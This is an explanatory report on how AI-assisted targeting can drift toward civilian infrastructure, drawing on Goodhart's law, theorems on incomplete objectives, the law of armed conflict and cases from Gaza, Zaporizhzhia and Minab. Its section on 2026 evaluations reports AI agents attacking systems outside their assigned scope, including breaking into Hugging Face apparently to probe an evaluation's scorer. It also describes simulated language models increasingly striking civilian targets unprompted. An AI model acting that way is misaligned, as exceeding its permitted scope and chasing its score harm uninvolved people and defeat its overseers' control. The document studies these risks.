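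*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways in which this happens, using a classification by the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The substation fits one of them well: extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. While vehicles are easy to hit, the strikes that cause the greatest enemy losses are also strikes that the commander wants. When vehicles become hard to hit, the search reaches a kind of target that still scores highly on enemy losses but that the commander does not want to strike. Weak optimisation may not reveal this problem, so a thousand tests at $p = 0.6$ would not help.

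In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting the highest scores also selects for whatever inflated them. The mislabelled substations are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant also name an adversarial form, in which someone else exploits the measure, as an enemy does by setting out rubber tanks to attract drones.

How much damage Goodhart's law does depends partly on how large the gaps between measure and goal can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model,

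$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal, and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and the effect is weak. Pushing up $M$ still tends to raise $G$, though by less than the measure suggests. If the discrepancies instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that enormous values turn up much more often, the relation reverses at the top. Among the highest values of $M$, a higher score goes with a worse result.

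For an attrition score, the discrepancy is everything the commander cares about that the score leaves out, including civilian harm and the enemy government's reaction. It is close to zero for most strikes on vehicles but could be enormous for a strike on a power station or a dam. This looks more like a thick-tailed distribution than a normal one, although the model was not built for strikes and only data on actual target lists could settle the question.

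The 2024 model treats the discrepancy as independent of the goal. That is unrealistic here, because the same failed transformer stops the trains and cuts power to the hospital. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have thin tails, and they give an example of harmful over-optimisation when the discrepancy has a thick tail.

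*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the effect also occurs in programs that learn by trial and error, across a wide range of simulated environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the mistake of rewarding a step towards a goal as though it were the goal, which is especially relevant to attrition. In its main example, a program can stay at an intermediate stage or try to move on to the final one. Even a small reward for the intermediate stage can make staying there the best-scoring policy. Enemy losses are also an intermediate stage, so a program that scores only those losses would value the substation just as highly even if the other government were about to concede the border.

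### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The best-known mathematical result about incomplete objectives comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). People in the paper's model care about $L$ attributes of the world and give a machine an objective that covers only $J$ of them, where $J$ is smaller than $L$. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

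Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one in its objective, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

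This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. But for any chosen level of human welfare, however low, the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push people below it. The first is that the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. This tends to hold when people value each further gain less than the one before, or when each gain takes more resources than the last. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough to push welfare below the chosen level.

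They illustrate this with a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the machine maximises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. A site that started with a total of 16 would therefore finish worse off, even though its total may rise at first.

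Some of the theorem's assumptions fit war better than others. A strike on a tank in an empty field doesn't harm civilians, so early in a war an army can inflict more losses without doing more civilian harm. The trade-off begins once the easy targets are gone, as in the example when $p$ falls. The condition on how far an attribute omitted from the score can fall is easy to meet, because a city can lose all its power and water. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed and that optimisation continues indefinitely, but armies run out of weapons, wars end, and ministers change the scoring, as Ukraine's have. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect drift towards harming whatever the score omits, but it gives no way to calculate how soon or how far. An army with few weapons might never reach the harmful range.

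Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about any fixed objective that scores outcomes, if the machine pursuing it is capable enough. They point out that most known cases of machines exploiting badly specified objectives have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. This is a fair reason for caution about the whole argument, though fixing the objective after a strike does not restore the hospital's power. Their proofs also show that limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. An army can do this by limiting where a program may choose targets. If the program may only choose targets inside the disputed strip, it cannot select a substation outside it, however high the substation would score.

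The philosopher Sven Neth discusses the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). According to Cross and colleagues, he finds the theorem insightful but objects that it covers only objectives that leave something out entirely. An objective could instead include everything people care about but weigh it too crudely.

Cross and colleagues study objectives of this second type. In their example, a program runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Such an objective can increase with both and still lead the program to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The underlying theorem concerns outcomes where no valued quantity can be increased without reducing another. If people would regard any of these outcomes as terrible, some objective that includes everything they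 value will still lead to it.

The penalty of 0.1 per unit of harm counts civilian harm, but weighs it against enemy losses at a rate that a commander might reject after seeing the resulting strikes. Including a penalty for civilian harm is better than leaving it out, but the main decision is how large to make it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every attribute missing from its objective at its present level. This removes the problem in theory, but in practice the designers would have to list the things they had failed to list, or restrict the machine's effects on the world in general, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers the attributes they care about most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters if the machine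 wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. In the example, an officer who reviewed the objective while $p$ was falling from 0.6 to 0.4 could add a term for civilian harm before the substation reached the top of the list.

### What the program would have to know about the law

Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack on a power station is lawful depends on facts that an attrition score does not include. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks on objects to military objectives and defines these with a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just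 Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that states that have not joined the treaty accept the same definition as customary law.

Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, writing in the Yale Law Journal, stress that international law recognises only military objectives and civilian objects, so a dual-use object has no status of its own. They argue that decades of attacks on dual-use objects, in which the United States has played a critical part, have blurred the line between the two categories. Just Security's article agrees about the categories and adds that a power plant supplying a command post can be a military objective even when nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. The attacker takes those civilians into account at a later stage, when weighing the expected harm.

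A program could apply the two-part test only if it had current data on what the substation supplies, which a photograph does not show. If the enemy's trains switch to diesel, the substation may become a civilian object again, although it looks the same and its database entry has not changed. The attacker must also judge each object separately. One fuel depot supplying battle tanks does not make "fuel" a lawful category of target, so the southern army in the border-war example could not rely on its drones' list of categories alone. Within a single depot, only the storage tanks that serve the military are lawful targets.

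An object can also qualify through its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use of it. This requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy's military will use the object. The mere possibility of military use is not enough, and a program that predicts enemy behaviour can find that possibility in almost every warehouse in the country.

The law and an expected-value calculation also treat doubt differently. According to the Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets*, an attacker who is unsure about an object's status must presume that it is civilian. An expected-value calculation instead multiplies the object's value by the probability that it is military. If a building has a 40 per cent chance of being a headquarters worth 10 points, the program gives it 4 points, the same as a target that is certainly military and worth 4. Under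 the law, the building should not be on the list, because it is more likely than not to be civilian.

Even if an object qualifies as a military objective, the proportionality rule makes a strike on it unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm includes reverberating effects the attacker could reasonably foresee, such as the failure of hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment after a power cut. Just Security notes that the outer limits of this duty are unclear. But a program that counted only the damage to a substation itself would clearly omit harm that the rule covers.

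Proportionality, like a penalty, weighs harm against advantage, but it gives a different answer in the worked example. Striking the substation gains 4 points of advantage and causes 20 units of harm whether the vehicles are easy to hit ($p = 0.6$) or hard to hit ($p = 0.3$), so if the harm is excessive in the first case, it is also excessive in the second. The program's choice changes between the two cases because the program compares the substation with the vehicles, whereas proportionality compares a strike's advantage with the harm that strike causes.

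The duty to take precautions does depend on the alternatives. An attacker must take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, including verifying the target and considering other targets that would achieve the desired military effect with less risk to civilians. At $p = 0.6$, the vehicles are clearly the better choice. At $p = 0.3$, a lawyer could argue that attacking them no longer achieves a similar effect, so the duty to prefer them weakens just as the program's scoring begins to favour the substation. Target drift can therefore be lawful at every step, but the enemy government may still treat the first strike on its power grid as crossing a threshold.

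Some rules come closer to hard prohibitions. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists specially protected objects, including medical units, places of worship, and the food and water supplies that civilians need to survive. Articles 54 and 56 of the Protocol protect those supplies, along with dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they would otherwise qualify as military objectives. These protections have narrow exceptions, and countries outside the treaty, such as the United States, do not accept every detail as binding. Still, a programmer can enter the coordinates of dams and hospitals much more easily than write code to judge whether civilian harm is "excessive".

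Governments also disagree about how far the definition of a military objective extends. The United States includes objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil for export, because the revenue pays for the war. Most states and commentators reject this because nearly every productive business in a country at war could qualify. Defenders of the American position say that it applies the ordinary test to economic targets rather than replacing it. The designers of a targeting program would have to choose between these views. If the score gave credit for lost revenue, an oil terminal could enter the target set even if it supplied no fuel to the army, and the country that owned it might see the strike as a crime.

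### Safeguards that stand between the list and the strike

Armed forces do not usually let a formula choose targets unchecked. The American military, for instance, keeps no-strike lists of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and its lawyers advise commanders on planned strikes. A critic of the drift argument can reasonably say that these checks would prevent any strike on the substation in the example.

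A no-strike list is a hard prohibition, so it stops targeting from drifting towards a hospital however the scores change, provided that the hospital's entry is correct and reaches whoever fires. Both conditions have failed in attacks planned without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In October 2015 an American gunship killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it.

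The safeguard is weaker for dual-use objects. A substation that powers a military railway may pass the two-part test, so a lawyer cannot reject it simply because it is a substation, and somebody has to weigh the harm each time. If an officer rejects it and its score stays the same, the program will put it at the top of the next list again, so the substation is safe only as long as officers keep rejecting it.

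These checks also depend on governments wanting them. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has overseen the dismantling of programmes to reduce civilian harm and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". In the same article, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch says that focusing only on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. Common Dreams is a campaigning outlet, and weaker civilian-harm programmes do not mean that no-strike lists have been abolished. But anyone relying on legal review has to assume that it will survive the war, including a change of minister.

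The target set is most likely to expand to include civilian infrastructure when an object's civilian or military status depends on its current use, and in forces whose reviewers are few, badly informed or under pressure to approve targets. This is a narrower claim than saying that autonomous weapons will bomb hospitals.

### Attacks on power grids that people ordered

Armies were bombing electricity supplies long before this software existed. Hathaway and colleagues note that most accounts of dual-use targeting begin with the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led aircraft attacked Iraq's power stations. Russia has struck Ukraine's grid repeatedly since October 2022. Just Security reports that Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries in July 2026, killing eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. In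 the war with Iran, American strikes have hit bridges, railways and energy sites, and Iran has attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90 per cent of its drinking water from desalination. President Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz.

Leaders made these choices to cut off supplies, punish the enemy or frighten it into stopping, and none of the accounts attributes the choices to an optimiser. An attack on a power station is therefore not in itself evidence of target drift. No public case shows a fielded program moving from vehicles to a power grid as in the example.

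Human planners on several sides have judged infrastructure worth attacking, so a program that estimates enemy losses accurately might well select it too. This history also suggests that in many wars the software would make little difference, because the government has already decided to attack the grid. Drift matters most in a war like the border example, where both governments want to leave the grid alone but have not programmed that limit into their software.

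When a leader orders an attack on infrastructure, other governments can object to the decision. In 2024 Celeste Wallander, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States had raised Ukraine's targeting of critical infrastructure with Kyiv. The Ukrainian government knew what it had decided and could defend the policy or change it. If a targeting program had instead started ranking infrastructure higher because vehicles had become harder to hit, officials might have first learned of the change from the complaint.

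## What AI-assisted targeting has struck, in war and in tests

When an army that uses AI hits a school or a petrol station, there are three likely explanations. The system's targets may have drifted towards civilian objects, as in the substation example. Commanders may have decided to accept such strikes. Or a person or a program may have mistaken the building for something else, for example because a photograph was out of date. An army can correct drift by changing the objective function or the list of permitted targets, but those changes won't fix a bad order or a mistaken identification.

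To show drift, an investigator would have to know what the system was scoring and find that its choices changed while its orders stayed the same. Armies rarely publish this information. The most direct evidence so far comes from a simulation in which the researcher wrote the instructions and recorded every choice.

### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, choose targets. Drinkall picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 because their makers had contracts with the US Department of Defense.

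Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. It began with Oceana launching a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. The other four countries included a powerful friend of Eastland and a mediator. For 14 days, each country chose up to three actions a day from a menu and could also send messages. After each day, another model summarised the consequences, and the countries received this summary before choosing again.

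Half of the 30 actions on the menu were non-violent, such as peace talks, patrols and sanctions. The rest were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power facility, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the simulated war 30 times with each model, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

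The civilian and dual-use target rates are the average number of strikes on each type of target per simulation. Simulated civilian harm assigns each of these strikes an expected death toll based on real attacks on similar places, such as 10 for a power facility and 210 for a hospital. These values are rough. The hospital figure is the average of three attacks with recorded tolls of 60, 100 and 471, and Drinkall deliberately used the deadliest attacks that clearly fitted each category. The measure is useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how many people would die.

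All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and they attacked dual-use targets far more often:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
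| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 0% | 12.7% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to drift. For the three models combined, the share of days with a civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent at the start of the war to 25.3 per cent at the end. The average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five.

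The models struck civilian targets far less often than they would have by choosing at random, but they avoided them less and less as the war went on. Six countries taking three actions a day make up to 252 choices in a simulation. Random choice would make about 42 of those civilian strikes and another 42 dual-use strikes. LLaMA, which attacked civilian targets most often, averaged fewer than four civilian strikes per simulation.

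The menu described a strike on the refugee camp as causing "extensive civilian harm", so the models can't have mistaken what they were attacking. The instructions told each model to consider its country's objectives and to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. Nobody ordered these strikes, so the change of targets fits part of the definition of target drift.

It is much less clear that an objective caused the change. The models had no score for enemy losses, only a short written profile of each country. In its profile, Oceana saw military dominance as the clearest path to regional security. The mechanism in the substation example was also missing, because the menu stayed the same and no falling hit probability pushed the models away from military targets. They may have been answering each other's attacks in kind, or continuing a familiar sort of story in which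 a war gets worse. Drinkall collected a brief explanation from each country every day but left analysing them to future research. A stronger test would give some models an enemy-loss score and others none, then compare what they attacked.

Drinkall also warns that including so many strikes among the available actions may have encouraged aggression. Some of the differences between models could be due to chance: LLaMA made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini, but GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either. The region had little consistent effect. Newer models have since replaced all three, none of which was adapted for military use. No human officers played the same game for comparison, so nobody knows whether they would have shown more restraint.

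### Lavender and the demand for targets in Gaza

Israel's Lavender software rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group (Fortune, 2024). According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and their homes as possible targets. A separate system, the Gospel, marked buildings.

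The length of Lavender's list depended on the score at which a person became a target. Lowering this cut-off adds people with weaker links to an armed group, even if the program and data stay the same. Officers told the magazine that the cut-off changed and that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets. One said that on days when too few people scored high enough, they attacked at a lower threshold.

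The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had already set out a vision of AI-powered warfare in a book published under a pseudonym, according to The Conversation. Progressive Hub, which reprints part of the investigation, quotes a complaint in the book about a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving new targets.

The lower threshold brought in less valuable targets, as the fourth weapon did in the assignment example. In Gaza, however, people knowingly lowered the threshold, so it was a human policy, even if the pressure behind it came from how fast the army was using up its list of targets.

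The officers who reviewed the list had little chance of correcting it. Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation's description of their review as a "rubber stamp", with an officer normally spending about 20 seconds on a target, just to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. An officer could catch a woman listed by mistake this way, but not a man who shared a militant's name.

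The Israeli army's internal checks found that at least 10 per cent of the targets had no apparent association with Hamas, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. These were identification errors, but an army that knows its error rate and goes ahead has also decided how many errors to accept.

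The army also decided how many civilian deaths it would accept in a strike. According to the news platform Nordot, officers said the limit was 15 or 20 for a low-ranking Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander. The original text, reposted by the AI Incident Database, says the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate one commander. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when a target returned home, often to his family, which made high civilian tolls more likely.

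A limit of 20 deaths protects people only if the estimate of who is in the building is correct. According to IMEMC, a Palestinian news service, the investigation found that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. If the software counts 10 people in a house that holds 25, it allows a strike that the limit should have stopped, much as undercounting the harm put the substation back on the list. Officers also sometimes bombed a house when the target was elsewhere, because they had not checked in real time.

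The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in April 2024. It says that Lavender is only a database and that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently, and that its forces do not strike when they expect excessive harm to civilians. In both accounts a person is involved between the listing of a target and the strike, but the accounts differ on what that person did.

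The testimony comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of the system. That is substantial evidence for a secret programme, but outsiders cannot check it, and Fortune did not verify it. The Guardian's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. If the accounts are accurate, the army set a low standard for review and a high limit on civilian deaths, then used software to produce targets quickly enough to take advantage of both.

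### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is more like the southern army's drones in the border-war example. It dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and the other main accounts relay its findings. These accounts include Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

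Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

The investigators first suspected autonomy because drones recovered in the area had no antennas for remote control. This was weak evidence by itself because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without antennas could be following a route programmed before take-off. The drones also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computer, but students and start-ups use the same one.

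The unencrypted software was much better evidence. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the computer contained object-recognition code and pictures of the terrain. The experts concluded from the code that the system had learned to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

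It is still an inference that the drone selected the tanks in its last seconds, because it never reached them and the point of impact cannot confirm its target. Some of the evidence also concerns this type of drone more than this particular one. The New York Times' reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the investigators analysed debris from several strikes in the region. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, says that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

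Even if the investigators are right, the case doesn't show target drift. Russian operators picked a petrol station, and developers had trained the software to look for propane tanks. Local officials say Russia has aimed these experimental drones at petrol stations and fuel pumps as well as military sites, which suggests that striking fuel sites is a policy. The drone probably hit the building by mistake. No evidence has emerged that it was maximising Ukrainian losses, or that its target categories had changed since the developers set them.

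### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

The best-supported death toll for the Minab school strike is just over 150. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.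 A July headline by Sgourdou (2026), relaying CNN's reporting for HuffPost Greece, still gave the number as 168 schoolgirls. This conflicts with the prosecutor's count, in which 73 of the 120 pupils were boys.

The American government has not published an explanation. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, although the fragments came from a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and officials familiar with it told Bloomberg anonymously that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. In mid-October, advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth planned to hold back the report until after the 3 November elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

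The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports what Bloomberg's sources said went wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from the following year show a football pitch and brightly painted structures. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, so the target's label stayed the same. Sgourdou cites CNN's finding that military personnel ignored warnings about old information in the database.

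The AI in this case was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff process possible targets. Preparing a target list used to take staff hours, and Maven helped them do much of the work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected the system to detect old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not.

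Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. The company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

Other failures came from human decisions. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace left less time for checks. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose less harmful alternatives, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

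The pace matters because an army that strikes more targets acts on more of the errors in its database. Suppose one entry in 500 is out of date. An army that strikes 50 targets in a day will usually hit none of the outdated ones, but one that strikes 1,000 will hit two on average. Maven could make such a mistake more likely without misidentifying anything, because it helped staff work through the list faster. It also gave some of them the impression that software was doing a check that no one was in fact making.

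The school was on the target list because the database still classed it as a military site, not because a score had started to favour schools. The pace and the staff cuts then made the error harder to catch. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had similarly been mistaken for an arms agency. A UN-backed fact-finding mission called the strike on the school indiscriminate and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, a conclusion the White House dismissed. The mission's finding concerns legal responsibility, and the attackers could still have believed that the school was a military site.

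### AI agents that attacked systems outside their scope

The nearest observed parallel to target drift comes from tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Developers and government institutes give these agents hacking exercises to find out how dangerous they are. Each exercise specifies which systems the agent is supposed to attack, but in several cases in 2026, agents attacked other systems.

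In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

If METR is right, this is much closer to drift than anything known from Gaza, Zaporizhzhia or Minab. The agents had a task and a score, and they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the exercise in pursuit of that score, though nobody had told them to. This motive is an interpretation of their records and behaviour, and a program's stated reasoning may not reliably show what caused its actions.

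The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured similar behaviour in simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so its rate does not describe what an ordinary user would get. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect more capable models to keep to their scope better.

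Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into three real organisations. The tests were misconfigured, so human error accounts for at least part of the breaches.

None of these agents controlled a weapon or had enemy losses as its objective. A drone that can only recognise vehicles cannot search for its scorer. The comparison fits planning software better, particularly if the software can search widely and take many steps without approval. Its developer could not assume that the software will stay within a limit just because the limit is written into the task. Removing its access to everything outside the limit would be safer.

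### The cases compared

The table gives the cause that public evidence supports best in each case.

| Case | Cause best supported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drinkall's simulated air war | Targets changed without orders, for reasons not yet established | Good that the change occurred in the simulations; weak on its cause and on military systems |
| Lavender in Gaza | Human policy on cut-offs, review and civilian deaths, with identification errors the army knew about | Moderate: six unnamed officers with first-hand experience, whose account the Israeli military rejects |
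| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | Human choice of the station and the target categories, followed by a probable navigation error | Moderate: readable code and wreckage, but one main investigation and an inferred final target |
| School at Minab | Outdated data, with a fast campaign and fewer checks | Fairly strong on the outdated data; weaker on the role of AI, which rests on anonymous officials and an unpublished report |
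| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Target drift outside weapons, as agents pursued information about their score | Strong that the attack happened; moderate on the motive |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Unrequested attacks outside the scope, cause not established | Good for the simulated rates; weak as a guide to weapons |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Misconfigured tests, at least in part | Moderate: the company's own disclosure |

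## How two opposing systems drive each other upward

In April 2011 two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million, although both programs worked as designed. The biologist Michael Eisen reconstructed how it happened in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). *The Making of a Fly* was out of print, and used copies cost as little as $35.54. The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies.

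Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made profnath's copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered, so it needed a margin.

Multiplying 0.9983 by 1.270589 gives about 1.2684, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day. The prices that Eisen recorded fit these multiples. The more expensive copy reached $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, and eight more daily increases at the same rate would bring it to within $50 of its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

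Neither program had an upper price limit. Each seller could have tested its program for months against ordinary competitors without finding a fault, because the spiral occurred only when the two programs responded to each other. If bordeebook had used a multiple of 1.001, the product of the two sellers' multiples would have been just below one, and both prices would have drifted downwards.

No opposing system is known to have reacted to the systems used in Gaza, Zaporizhzhia and Minab. Predictions of how two targeting systems would interact therefore have to rely on mathematics and on other fields where programs react to each other, such as pricing and share trading.

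### A model of strikes and counterstrikes

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

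Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of armament. $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. $g$ and $h$ represent hostility that exists whatever the other side does. The countries settle into a stable balance if $ab > kl$, meaning that restraint outweighs mutual fear.

The same equations can describe strikes if $x$ and $y$ are the numbers that each army launches in a round. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, so that last round's strikes carry over only through the enemy's reaction to them. Moving forward one round at a time then gives

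$$x_{t+1} = g + k\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = h + l\,x_t.$$

In each round, each army launches a baseline number of strikes, plus a certain number more for every strike it received in the last round. That additional number per strike received is the army's response multiplier. For the exchange to be stable, the product of the two armies' multipliers must be below one ($kl < 1$), just as with the booksellers.

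With a baseline of 10 strikes on both sides, a modest difference in the multiplier changes the outcome completely:

| Round | Strikes per side, multiplier 0.8 | Strikes per side, multiplier 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 61.1 |
| 6 | 36.9 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 94.9 |
| 8 | 41.6 | 114.4 |

If each round has 10 strikes plus 0.8 times the number in the previous round, the exchange levels off at 50 strikes a round, because 10 plus 0.8 times 50 is 50. If the multiplier is 1.1, the exchange passes 100 strikes a round in round eight and keeps growing. An officer who saw only the first three rounds would see both exchanges rising, but the increases shrink from 8 to 6.4 strikes at 0.8 and grow from 11 to 12.1 at 1.1.

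Eight rounds take eight days if the armies exchange strikes once a day, and 80 minutes if they do so every ten minutes. The faster exchange is far more dangerous even with the same multiplier, because a general who receives a report every morning would see the slower one growing but would learn of the faster one only when it had long passed 100.

A stable exchange can also be much larger than either government wanted. With multipliers of 0.9, it settles at 100 strikes a round, and with 0.99, at 1,000. Commanders who keep the product of the multipliers below one avoid endless growth, but they might still cross several of the enemy's thresholds before the exchange settles.

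### Who can stop the growth

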